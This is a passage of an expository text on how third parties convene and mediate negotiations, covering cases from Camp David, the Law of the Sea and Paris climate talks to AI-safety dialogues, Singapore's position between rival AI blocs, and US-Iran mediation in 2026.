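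Either rival power can refuse a deal, so a chair can favour one side only within the bargaining range. With the earlier range of 0.45 to 0.55 for A, a chair who favoured A could propose 0.54 and B would still gain by accepting, but B would refuse 0.56. If the range is empty, even a skilled chair cannot produce a deal.

### Invitations, rank and agenda

When too many governments take part in a negotiation, they give speeches instead of bargaining, but governments that are left out tend to reject the result. At talks in Montreal in 2000 on trade in genetically modified organisms, the Colombian chair, Juan Mayr, dealt with this by seating a few spokespeople for each bloc at one table while everyone else watched.

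For talks between Washington and Beijing on AI, the harder choice is whom to invite from each country. Diplomats can speak for their governments but may not understand AI systems, and the engineers who do understand them can't make commitments. A convener who has chosen badly will notice delegates reading prepared statements and referring every question back to their governments.

Senior delegates can make decisions that junior ones cannot, but they also find it harder to back down, and nobody above them can rescue the talks. Bringing in leaders while the text is still full of alternatives is therefore risky. A secluded place helps because delegates who are not facing cameras can change their minds. When President Carter took the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to Camp David in 1978, one American spokesman briefed the press for all three delegations.

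The order of the agenda can decide a negotiation's outcome. At the World Trade Organization's conference in Cancún in 2003, the Mexican chair, Luis Ernesto Derbez, began the last day's bargaining with investment and other new subjects that many developing countries did not want to negotiate. They refused, and he closed the conference without returning to agriculture, which mattered far more to most of them.

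Two delegations can also arrive with different agendas. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Track II dialogue on AI between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, thinks this happened in the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China. In the Brookings podcast he calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides had prepared too little and expected different things. A convener can guard against this by asking each government, weeks ahead, to write down what it wants to discuss and what it hopes to get from the meeting.

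### Private soundings

EU officials call a chair's private meetings with each delegation "confessionals". Fey and Ramsay's theorem suggests that a government will exaggerate its resolve in such a meeting. It has less reason to lie about its priorities. The trade in the earlier two-part dispute depended on someone knowing which part each side valued more. A chair will probably learn more by asking a government what matters most to it than by asking how far it will go.

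Sadat came to Camp David with a tough formal proposal, but he also privately gave Carter a list of concessions he could make. Carter therefore knew the proposal was an opening position and could keep the Israelis from treating it as final.

Soundings go wrong when the convener and a party remember them differently. Late in the Camp David talks, Carter left a meeting with Begin believing that Israel would build no new settlements in the occupied territories while negotiations on Palestinian self-rule continued. Begin maintained that he had promised only a three-month freeze. The dispute soured relations for months. If Begin had been asked to confirm a written note of the meeting before anyone announced a deal, the two men might have discovered their disagreement in time.

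### One draft, held by the chair

In the single negotiating text procedure, which the American negotiation scholar Roger Fisher promoted, the chair writes a draft that commits nobody, instead of having the parties trade proposals. She asks each party what is wrong with the draft, revises it and asks again. When she cannot improve it any further, she asks each party to accept or reject it.

The two-part dispute, in which each side values its preferred part at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, shows why this can work. The chair's first draft splits both parts equally, which is worth 0.5 to each side. Each side complains most about the part it values more, so her next draft gives each three-quarters of its preferred part and a quarter of the other, which is worth 0.6 to each. After another round of complaints, she proposes the full trade, in which each side gets all of its preferred part, worth 0.7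 to each. Neither side has offered a concession, and complaining about a draft is easier than making an offer because it gives nothing away.

At Camp David, Begin and Sadat argued so badly in the first three days that Carter kept them apart for most of the remaining ten. The Americans wrote a text and carried it between the cabins. Fisher and William Ury count about 23 drafts in *Getting to Yes* (1981). Carter worked on the Sinai section himself, with one legal adviser from each side. These methods were not the only reason for the agreement, since Carter also had leverage. The United States promised to help Israel replace the air bases it would give up in Sinai. A convener without money could have used the same drafting procedure but could not have paid for the bases.

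The UN's third conference on the law of the sea used the procedure with about 150 states. Its 1974 session in Caracas ended with many rival proposals and no common text. In 1975 the conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe, asked the chair of each of the three main committees to write one. The texts were not binding, but any state that disliked a provision now had to persuade others to change it.

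Chairs could also misuse their control of the draft. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, rewrote provisions that delegates had worked out over weeks in a group led by the Norwegian minister Jens Evensen. The chief American delegate, Elliot Richardson, rejected the new text and objected that Engo had written it in private. The following year the conference decided that any change to the text first needed wide support in open session.

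The same talks partly answer the question of where a chair's information can come from. Tommy Koh of Singapore led the group on what mining companies should pay. Its delegates used a computer model of mining profits built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so neither side had to take the other's word, or Koh's, about profits. According to Fisher and Ury, the model convinced India that the large up-front fee it wanted would make mining impossible, and convinced the Americans that companies could afford some fee.

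A chair can spend years bringing delegates to agree on a text and still lose a country's support when an election changes its government. The conference adopted its convention in 1982, after nine years of negotiation, by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it because the Reagan administration, which had taken office the year before, would not accept the rules on seabed mining. In 1994 governments rewrote much of those rules to satisfy industrial countries.

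### Copenhagen and Paris

The Copenhagen climate conference and the Paris conference six years later both had to produce a global agreement that nearly 200 governments would accept by consensus.

The Danish hosts in Copenhagen had prepared a draft and shown it to a limited group of governments. *The Guardian* published a leaked version on the second day, and many developing countries concluded that the open negotiations were only for show. More than 40,000 people had applied to attend, in a centre that held 15,000. With two days left, the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over the chair from his more experienced climate negotiator, Connie Hedegaard. About 120 leaders then arrived to find a text in which many alternatives were still unsettled.

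A small group of leaders drafted a short accord, and President Obama settled its last points with China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Rasmussen presented it to the full conference in the middle of the night and gave delegates an hour to consider it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia and others objected, some to its contents and some to how it was negotiated. Because adoption required consensus, their objections blocked it, and the conference only "took note" of the accord.

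The French hosts in 2015 reversed most of these choices. Leaders gave their speeches on the opening day and went home, leaving ministers and officials to negotiate. The foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, promised there would be no secret text, gave every government his drafts at the same time and heard objections in a committee open to all. He also met delegations privately, but told everyone he was doing so.

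Fabius also used the chair's power bluntly when he needed it. On the last day, American officials found that the text said rich countries "shall" cut emissions where they had expected "should", which could have required a vote in the US Senate. The secretariat read out the change as a technical correction. Fabius then gavelled the agreement through before Nicaragua, which wanted to object, had spoken. Almost every other government wanted the deal, and nobody challenged the ruling.

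Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015 differed in more than their chairing. By 2015 the United States and China had announced their climate targets together, and governments had agreed to set their own targets, which left much more room for a deal. Cancún in 2010 is a fairer comparison with Copenhagen, because only a year had passed and the issues had barely changed. The Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, consulted openly, and the conference adopted, over Bolivia's objection, much of what governments had refused to adopt in Copenhagen. Kai Monheim compares the two conferences in *How Effective Negotiation Management Promotes Multilateral Cooperation* (2015) and argues that the management of the talks made a real difference. Governments had also lowered their hopes by 2010 and feared a second public failure, so the comparison does not show how large the difference was.

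### After the meeting

A convener can keep the talks secret and still publish the agreed text. Secrecy during talks is easy to defend because a government finds it harder to change its position after publishing it. But if the result is also secret, each side can describe the deal in whatever way suits it at home.

The convener's last job is to follow up. The Camp David agreements gave Egypt and Israel three months to conclude a treaty, and they missed the deadline. In March 1979 Carter flew to Cairo and Jerusalem to settle the remaining points, and the two countries signed that month. The agreements also called for talks on Palestinian self-rule, but those never got the same attention from an American president and produced no agreement. A closing statement that names no date and no person responsible is an early sign that the follow-up will fail.

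### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore convened researchers from the United States and China, among other countries, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) records more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several governments' AI safety institutes. None of the listed contributors came from an American federal agency, a Chinese ministry or a large Chinese AI company, and all took part as individuals.

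The organisers used something close to a single negotiating text. A committee of eight from American universities, Tsinghua, the Mila institute in Quebec and a university in Singapore wrote a consultation draft. They based it on research agendas already published by companies, governments and academics, so it did not start as any country's proposal. Every participant received the draft, and the writers revised it several times after written comments and discussion at the meeting. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for Singapore's media and technology regulator, so the host was closely involved in the drafting.

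Terminology could easily have held them up, because researchers use words such as "control" and "alignment" in incompatible ways. The writers included a table of definitions, said it applied only to their document, and did not claim that their definitions were better than others. A convener could do the same for governments that disagree about what counts as a dangerous system.

The text covers three areas of research: how to assess the risks of an AI system, how to build one that behaves as intended, and how to monitor and correct it after release. It leaves out research on AI policy, so it does not address limits, enforcement or who should decide. It focuses on "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing results, and compares these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. These areas include risk thresholds and some verification methods.

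This choice of agenda probably explains much of the success. Both powers would benefit from a reliable test for dangerous abilities, and neither gives anything up by agreeing that somebody should look for one. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether they would accept a limit on AI itself.

The follow-up to the first meeting was better than most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The steering committee had grown to 14 members, and one of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. This time the contributors included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and a research academy under China's industry ministry. They added a fourth area, preparing society for AI failures and misuse. They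 also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which draws on rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

Some of the new material comes closer to what a treaty would need, such as the priority on hardware that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. But the new document still describes itself as "not a policy document". It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. The meetings did not set out to solve that problem. Spending on safety research still trails spending on more capable systems, although one purpose of the 2025 text was to close that gap.

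### Seven years of Brookings and Tsinghua

Brookings and Tsinghua convene their dialogue on AI and national security themselves, without a third country, so each government can ask a familiar source what happened. This is the Track II equivalent of the balanced team that did well in Menninga's study.

Hass and his colleague R. David Edelman, also a former official, make modest claims for the dialogue in the Brookings podcast. Edelman accepts that it has no better access than official talks but hopes that it contributes better ideas. Outsiders have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of one question, which officials seldom do. Because the participants do not speak for their governments, either government can take up an idea or deny any connection with it. The dialogue has also taken up new subjects before the governments had settled their positions. In 2020 two of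 its leaders, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and the retired American general John Allen, wrote in *Noema* magazine that participants had discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons.

Neither Hass nor Edelman credits the dialogue with a particular agreement. It may not have produced one, but an official who used an idea from the dialogue would have little reason to say so. The deniability that makes the talks useful also makes any influence they have hard to see, so most of the evidence comes from the participants, who are hardly neutral judges of their own seven years of work.

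Hass describes an uneven pace, in which some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and then one would get a lot done. A convener who judged such a dialogue after its second or third meeting might have closed it. Hass and Edelman think it survived bad periods in the relationship less because the two countries trusted each other than because both feared an unintended conflict and worried about terrorists or criminals using AI for biological or cyber attacks.

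### Hosting in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and its preparations show that hosting is much easier to plan than convening. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a collection of government papers from UVEK, the Swiss ministry responsible for communications, explains that Switzerland is inviting ministers because heads of state would bring more attention but add several million francs for security and protocol. A ministerial summit would cost about CHF 5 million, compared with roughly CHF 43 million for Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

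The draft budget of December 2025 came to CHF 4.9 million before a reserve. It set aside CHF 575,000 for communication and visibility, CHF 375,000 for lunches and coffee, and CHF 85,000 for the working groups that were to prepare the substance. Other budgets pay the salaries of the officials who do most of the preparation, so these figures understate the spending on substance. Still, the working-group money would cover some online sessions and one in-person meeting for each of about five groups.

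By August 2026 the estimate had risen to about CHF 6 million. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government gave the summit the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of coordination. It also promised that sponsors would have no influence on the agenda or the political results. The earlier papers had offered sponsors who paid at least CHF 250,000 a place on a panel in the official programme.

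In October, members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups objected that being a good host was not enough, Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported. They asked for more resources and an explicit goal that would lead to verifiable results. According to Blick (2026), the minister in charge, Albert Rösti, had described to an industry audience the smaller aim of a joint declaration, which governments would develop further a year later, when the United Arab Emirates hosts the summit.

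The government has since moved towards its critics. In November it agreed to accept motions that would commit it to work in Geneva for internationally agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models, according to cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The motions also call for independent testing and verification. The National Council, the lower house of parliament, still has to vote on them. Reaching agreement on such standards would require sounding out Washington and Beijing and circulating a draft well before June, and a single in-person meeting for each working group leaves little room for either.

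## How small states make themselves useful as go-betweens

A small state cannot match a great power's reach, but it can specialise in bringing others together. Switzerland, with about nine million people, and Singapore, with about six million, have both hosted Americans and Chinese for talks on AI, though neither could have made its guests agree to anything.

### Choosing a niche

Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, popularised the term niche diplomacy for this kind of specialising. In a 1991 book with Bruce Grant, he described it as concentrating resources where they are most likely to bring worthwhile returns, instead of trying to cover the whole field. A foreign ministry with 60 diplomats could assign two to each of 30 subjects and have no influence on any of them. If it assigned 20 to one subject for a decade, it might know more about it than a great power whose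 officials change posts every three years.

Andrew Cooper's collection *Niche Diplomacy* (1997) applied the idea of a diplomatic niche to middle powers after the Cold War, when countries such as Canada had more freedom to choose their own causes. Alan Henrikson, who wrote about Canada and Norway in 2005, treated a niche partly as a matter of public image. Governments ask Norway for help with peace talks because it is known for that work. Norwegian governments have cultivated this reputation for years, with support from voters who think their country should help with peace talks and from aid organisations that know the places at war.

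A government can specialize in mediation only if both parties accept it as a mediator. *Comparing Qatari and Norwegian models of small state conflict mediation* credits small mediators with credibility, trustworthiness and perceived legitimacy, drawing partly on Randa Slim's 1992 study of Algeria. These qualities depend on things a government can build up over the years: contacts on both sides, officials who keep secrets, money for flights and hotels, specialists, and the patience to stay with a dispute after larger states have lost interest.

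A mediator's weakness can help too. Zartman and Touval describe the fear that a powerful mediator will side with the opponent, which hardly arises with Norway. But a party may want a weak mediator for bad reasons. *Intervention without leverage* suggests that combatants who doubt a peace process may bring in a mediator without leverage to hedge their commitment to it. A government that half expects to walk out has reason to prefer a host who cannot punish it for leaving.

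### Why outsiders offer to mediate

Mediating takes time and can end in embarrassment, so the mediator has to get something out of it. Crescenzi and colleagues list approval at home, prestige abroad, influence over the disputants, and steadier trade and security ties as possible benefits. In their data on claims in the Western Hemisphere, every state in the Americas and every major power counts as a possible mediator in each year of each claim. States attempted mediation in 276 of these 168,031 cases, and 133 of the attempts produced an agreement.

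A state's power affected its likelihood of mediating more than anything else Crescenzi and colleagues measured. Other things being equal, the United States was about 109 times as likely to mediate as the weakest state, St Kitts and Nevis, and it did roughly a third of all the mediating. Outsiders were also much more likely to mediate if they traded heavily with the state defending the status quo, but trade with the state that wanted a change made no clear difference. The researchers speculate that partners of the defending state want to protect their existing trade, while partners of the challenger may prefer to wait and see whether it wins.

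From these figures we would expect small states to mediate very rarely, but the data leave out specialists such as Norway, Algeria and Qatar because they count only major powers as possible mediators from outside the Americas. The finding that democracies mediate more often also disappears when the researchers exclude the United States. That weakens the earlier suggestion that a free press makes a neutral mediator easier to believe, since the pattern may only reflect how often the United States got involved.

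### Algeria and the hostages in Iran

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. The United States froze Iran's assets and later broke off diplomatic relations. A year of diplomacy and a military rescue attempt failed to free the 52 Americans who were still captive. On 2 November 1980, Iran's parliament set four conditions for their release: an American promise not to interfere in Iran, the return of the frozen assets, an end to American legal claims and the return of the former Shah's wealth. The next day, Algeria announced that it would act as intermediary.

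The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Algeria was apt choice as intermediary on hostages*, published as the crisis ended, describes Algeria as having ties to both sides. Its long war of independence against France gave it standing with revolutionary Iran, while its main oil customers were in the United States and Europe. It had taken no side in Iran's war with Iraq. When Iran demanded $23 billion in December, Algerian negotiators let it be known that they did not sympathise, but they did not condemn Iran.

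The Stimson Center's *Lessons Learned Covering the Iran Hostage Crisis*, by a journalist who followed the talks for ABC News, shows how few people carried out Algeria's mediation. Algeria's ambassadors to Washington and Tehran travelled together between the two capitals. They left Washington on 31 December after meetings there and flew on to Iran the next day. In Algiers, the foreign minister and the head of the central bank met the American and Iranian delegations separately. The ambassadors told the journalist that a crisis needs one intermediary, with ties to both sides and no other job. They were describing their own success, but earlier efforts with several intermediaries had failed.

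The main obstacle was a commitment problem, which contacts and patience could not remove. If Iran released the hostages first, the United States could keep the money, and if the United States paid first, Iran could keep the hostages and demand more.

Algeria acted as the go-between for promises that Iran and the United States made to each other. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) announces the two governments' "interdependent commitments", based on the formal acceptance each had sent to Algeria. Iran and the United States signed separately, so Iran's leaders did not have to sign anything alongside the Americans. The money went into escrow, an account whose holder pays out only when agreed conditions are met, and the Declaration put the account under the instructions of Algeria's government and central bank.

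The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) recorded that on 20 January 1981 the United States had the Iranian assets moved to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran had to free the hostages once the account held just under $8 billion, and the Bank of England could release the money once Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. An Algerian aircraft flew the hostages out, so Algeria could certify their departure without relying on anyone else's word.

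The escrow account could secure the exchange of hostages for money, but not long-term promises such as the American pledge not to interfere in Iran. Those depended on Ronald Reagan, who became president on the day the hostages left. A day later, a State Department spokesman said that the new administration would have to study the agreements before committing itself to them. Algeria asked for an urgent explanation, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria* (1981). The reply, sent under the name of the new Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, promised that the administration "fully intends to carry out the obligations of the United States". If the administration had refused, Algeria could have done little except protest.

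It is hard to say how much Algeria contributed to the result. Iran needed money for its war with Iraq and had reason to settle before President Carter left office, so Algeria's timing was good. Algeria certainly gained the prestige that Crescenzi and colleagues describe. Reagan wrote to thank its president, and the Embassy of Algeria in Washington's *The Day Algiers Secured the Release of American Hostages Held in Iran* still advertises the episode. But Iran and the United States did not restore diplomatic relations, and in 2026 they were relying on intermediaries again.

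### Norway's back channel

By early 1993 official talks in Washington between Israel and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza had stalled, partly because they excluded the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO). *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* (Waage, 2005) describes the secret talks that bypassed them. The PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, had proposed Norway as a channel as early as 1979. Norway was one of Israel's best friends in Europe and an American ally, and Waage thinks these ties were part of its attraction for the PLO. Israel showed no interest until a Labour government took office in 1992 and some of its leaders judged that the PLO was weak enough to make a deal.

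The talks began that January in the town of Sarpsborg, between two Israeli academics and three PLO officials. The Norwegians booked flights and hotels, paid the bills, kept the meetings secret and stayed out of the room. Either side could take back anything it had offered, and nobody was to dwell on past grievances. Since the academics held no office, Israel could explore what the PLO would accept without committing itself. By March they had a joint draft, which included binding arbitration of unresolved disputes and a temporary trusteeship for Gaza after an Israeli withdrawal.

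In May the chief Palestinian negotiator, Abu Ala, threatened to leave unless Israel sent officials. Israel did, and its new legal adviser rewrote the draft, dropping the trusteeship and the arbitration. Norway's role also changed, as its new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, carried messages and suggested wording. When Arafat asked for a road between Gaza and the West Bank that would be outside Israeli control, Holst proposed "safe passage", which promised almost nothing, and told the Israeli foreign minister, Shimon Peres, that Arafat would probably accept it. On 18 August, with Peres close by in Stockholm, Holst spent eight hours on the telephone to Arafat and his colleagues in Tunis, settling the last points. Israel and the PLO signed the accord in Washington on 13 September.

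The Norwegians took care to treat both delegations equally, even giving them the same cars and hotel rooms. Waage argues that this hid the difference in power between the two sides. Norway had nothing to offer Israel or threaten it with, but it could offer the PLO aid and the prospect of Israeli recognition. She finds no evidence that the Norwegians tried to persuade Israel of the Palestinian view, or told the PLO where Israel might give way. She attributes this to Norway's knowledge that Israel could end the talks, and with them Norway's role, at any time, rather than to sympathy for Israel.

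To vary the earlier bargaining example, suppose that without a deal Israel could expect 0.7 of what was at stake and the PLO only 0.1. Both would gain from any deal that gave Israel between 0.7 and 0.9, and they would gain equally at 0.8. A go-between who wants a signature and cannot put pressure on Israel, which is able to wait, will keep pressing the PLO, so Israel's share ends up close to 0.9. The PLO is treated politely throughout and still signs, because even 0.11 is better than 0.1.

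Waage concludes that only a strong mediator, in effect the United States, could have done anything about the imbalance. That may be true, but her own account gives little reason to think the United States would have chosen to help the weaker party. In the Washington talks, it had backed Israel's refusal to discuss settlements and the legality of the occupation.

Holst's wish for a deal also affected what he reported. In July he gave Peres the impression that Arafat had understood Israel's terms and was committed to the talks, so the Israelis expected the Palestinians to come back ready to sign. Instead, the Palestinians held out on most issues, and the talks nearly collapsed. Kydd's mediator who wants only a deal has the same weakness, and Israel might have been wise to discount Holst's encouraging reports after this.

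Norway could not make either side keep the accord. With the arbitration clause gone, no outsider had the power to settle disputes over it, and the timetable depended heavily on Israel's assessment of Palestinian performance. In a later article, Waage writes that the Oslo process kept all its appeal in Norway long after its results had disappointed almost everyone else. If a mediator keeps its prestige even when its deal fails, concern for prestige gives it little incentive to hold out for lasting terms.

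### Qatar's money and its leaders

Norway ran its channel through a research institute and a few diplomats, while Qatar's rulers did much of the work themselves. The political scientist Mehran Kamrava attributes Qatar's successes to its perceived neutrality, its money for hosting talks and offering financial incentives, and the personal involvement of its top leaders. Conciliation Resources' *Qatar's mediation* notes that, in its efforts in Lebanon, Sudan and Yemen between 2006 and 2010, Qatar also had less historical baggage than the region's usual mediators, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

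Brookings Doha Center (2016) judges that before 2011 Qatar was better at defusing short-term crises than at resolving conflicts. In 2008, after fighting in Beirut, it brought Lebanon's rival factions to Doha, where they reached an agreement that averted a wider conflict but neglected the deeper issues. Qatar also brokered an agreement over the Houthi rebellion in Yemen, but it soon broke down amid friction between the two governments. A ruler who can call both sides and promise investment can get an agreement signed quickly, but someone then has to monitor what happens on the ground. Kamrava finds that Qatar lacked the administrators and field staff to do this, and that it underestimated how complicated the conflicts were.

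Relying on leaders' personal contacts has another drawback, since a state loses those contacts when the leaders leave. The emir who had built up Qatar's mediation abdicated in 2013, and his foreign minister left office too.

By then Qatar had also taken sides, supporting the opposition in Libya and Syria during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Brookings (2016) raised the concern that this had damaged its image as an impartial mediator, "perhaps irrevocably". In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt blockaded Qatar, accusing it of supporting militant groups, and Qatar then needed a mediator for its own dispute.

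*Superpower and Small-State Mediation in the Qatar Gulf Crisis* (Fraihat, 2020) compares the timing, leverage and interests of Kuwait and the United States as mediators, and concludes that Kuwait calmed the crisis while American involvement made it worse. This is only one crisis, and both countries were involved in the settlement that ended the blockade of Qatar in January 2021, after the article appeared. Kuwait's example is therefore better evidence that a small neighbour can keep a quarrel from escalating than that it can settle one alone.

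Qatar's reputation recovered sooner than Brookings had feared. In February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha after long talks there. Washington wanted Qatar's help because it could talk to militant groups, the same ability that had angered its neighbours. But like Norway, Qatar could not make the deal last. The Afghan government was not a party to it, and the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Qatar also could not guarantee its guests' safety. In September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha where Hamas's negotiators were meeting, although Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the region.

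### Singapore between Pax Silica and WAICO

In AI, Singapore has built similar assets to these three, with technical staff in place of Qatar's money and Norway's aid workers. It regularly holds a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. It has also brought researchers from both countries together for the Singapore Consensus on AI safety. But it now has to work between two competing groups.

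The US-led Pax Silica aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It has 24 members, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and Australia. Singapore signed as a founder in December 2025. The China-led WAICO was formally established in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members. It aims to coordinate AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to help developing countries build their own capabilities. Its members from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar, while the Philippines has joined Pax Silica.

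China has also invited Singapore to join WAICO. The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, told Parliament on 9 September that the government was considering the invitation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). Singapore does not seem to have answered since. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang in November, and The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* describes several new agreements on AI and trade but mentions no decision on WAICO.

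Both powers are pressing states in the middle to choose. Reuters reported in August that the United States was preparing to warn a dozen countries that it would exclude them from Pax Silica if they joined the Chinese framework. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials had lobbied ASEAN governments heavily before WAICO's launch and offered them "exclusive privileges" for their support. Teo told Parliament that comparing the two groups one to one is "less meaningful" than looking at Singapore's overall relationship with each partner.

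Singapore is subject to American chip export controls even though it is a member of Pax Silica. Under a rule issued in mid-November, exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington sees a "higher-than-normal" risk that the chips will reach China. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that several American agencies were also looking into chip exports, including whether the Singapore-based company Megaspeed had illegally diverted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. Jacob Helberg, the American undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said on 1 December that trustworthy buyers would keep their access, and praised Singapore's cooperation.

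Washington's stated reason was smuggling, so the rule should not be read as punishment for considering WAICO. Still, it put Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, on the same list as Malaysia and Indonesia, which had joined WAICO. Singapore has offered to help American officials check how companies there use advanced chips. That may well be sensible policy, but inspecting companies for one power will make it harder for a go-between to look impartial to the other.

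### Access or dependence

The optimistic view is that a state with a seat in both groups would hear each side's plans early and could explain each side to the other. The pessimistic view is that it would depend on both powers for essentials, and either could tell it to stop mediating.

A hypothetical example shows why Singapore might wait. Suppose it values its place in Pax Silica at 5, a place in WAICO at 3, and the extra standing from belonging to both at 1. If it joins WAICO and Washington accepts this, it has 9. If Washington expels it from Pax Silica, it has 3. Staying out of WAICO leaves it with 5, so joining is the better choice only if the chance of expulsion is below two in three. If access to American chips came to depend on Pax Silica and made membership worth 20, the chance would have to be below about one in five. While the invitation stays open, Singapore loses little by waiting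 and can find out whether the American warning is serious.

The warning may be partly a bluff, since expelling a hub for data centres and chip trade would also hurt the group. Washington may be more tolerant of a useful go-between than of an ordinary member. But Singapore would be risking its chip supply by relying on these guesses.

So far Singapore has not needed the second membership to work with both the United States and China. Staff from Chinese companies contributed to the second Singapore Consensus five months after Singapore signed up to Pax Silica. By November Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, had finished comparing its AI governance framework with that of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute in Beijing. Singapore has also matched its AI Verify testing framework against the risk management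 framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Norway's case supports the same conclusion, since the PLO wanted a channel through a friend of Israel and did not ask Norway to distance itself from Israel first.

These comparisons, called mappings, list which requirements in two frameworks correspond, so that a company need not prove the same thing twice. They also give Singapore knowledge of its own, which Fey and Ramsay's theorem suggests a useful mediator needs, but that knowledge is limited. If 80 of 100 Singaporean requirements had an American counterpart and 80 had a Chinese one, as few as 60 might have both. Matching published rules also does not show what either government would accept in a treaty.

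WAICO membership would let Singapore see how China and its partners argue about rules before they publish them, which the mappings cannot do. But Singapore will have other chances to meet both powers. It chairs ASEAN in 2027, and the chair hosts the East Asia Summit, which includes both the United States and China. ASEAN has no common position on the two groups, so Singapore could raise AI there without having to defend either.

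On the pessimistic view, Singapore is in more danger of favouring one side than of being shut out. Norway favoured the side that could end its role as mediator. Singapore depends on American chips and on trade with China, and these pressures may not balance out. Washington's threats are more immediate on a question such as whether Chinese companies may rent computing power in Singapore, so Chinese officials would have reason to expect Singapore to give way to the Americans. On a question about Chinese trade, the Americans might expect it to give way to China. Singapore is therefore most credible on subjects where neither power is demanding anything of it, such as how to test an AI model or describe an accident.

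Algeria's escrow account suggests a task of that kind. Suppose both governments agreed to exchange reports on serious AI accidents, but neither wanted to reveal its failures first. Each could give its report to Singapore, which would pass both on once it had received both. Singapore would need no power over either government to do this, but it would have trouble checking the reports. Algeria could count 52 people getting on an aeroplane, whereas a report that leaves out the worst accident looks much like a complete one. Singapore's engineers might spot some omissions, especially in reports about models they had tested themselves, but they would have nothing to compare with reports on secret military systems.

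## Why rivals accept a third party: the US-Iran talks of 2026

A government can prepare for years to mediate and never get the chance, because both sides have to want its help. The United States and Iran, at war since 28 February 2026, accepted help from Pakistan and then from Qatar. Oman had far more experience of mediating between them but lost that role when the fighting began. The deal that Pakistan and Qatar helped produce in June collapsed within weeks.

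### Four reasons to consent

The best-known theory of consent concerns timing. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that parties start to negotiate seriously only when each believes it is stuck in a painful conflict it cannot win by escalating, which he calls a mutually hurting stalemate. Each must also believe that a negotiated way out is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it. These beliefs make talks possible but do not guarantee them.

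Suppose a government loses 3 units for each month of war and would gain 20 by forcing the enemy to give in. If it thinks another month has a one-in-five chance of doing that, the expected gain is 4, which is more than the loss, so it fights on. If it comes to think the chance is only one in ten, the expected gain falls to 2, and it has a reason to look for a way out. The enemy has to reach a similar conclusion at about the same time.

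In El Salvador, the rebels' offensive of November 1989 changed both sides' estimates of what they could win by fighting. It reached the capital but did not set off the popular uprising the rebels had hoped for, and it showed the country's elites that the army could neither protect them nor crush the rebels. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, dated the chance of a negotiated peace from that offensive.

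Casualties are only a rough guide to ripeness, because ripeness depends on what the parties believe. South Africa's government and its opponents negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because both feared a catastrophe that had not yet happened. Pain can also make a party more stubborn. During the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, Washington expected pressure to make Iran agree to a deal. But Iran's leaders took the pressure as a sign that the United States had not repented, so holding out became a kind of victory.

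Critics object that analysts recognise a ripe moment only once talks have succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look for it beforehand in leaders' statements and battlefield evidence. He concedes that the theory cannot predict when a party will stop trying to break out of a stalemate and start negotiating.

A second reason to accept a mediator is political cover. A mediator can take the blame for an unpopular concession and make a leader's case for compromise more credible. *Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley 2010) tested this on international crises since the First World War and found that mediation was more likely when leaders risked more at home by seeking peace, and when they were more likely to make concessions. In very damaging conflicts, governments seemed to need less cover.

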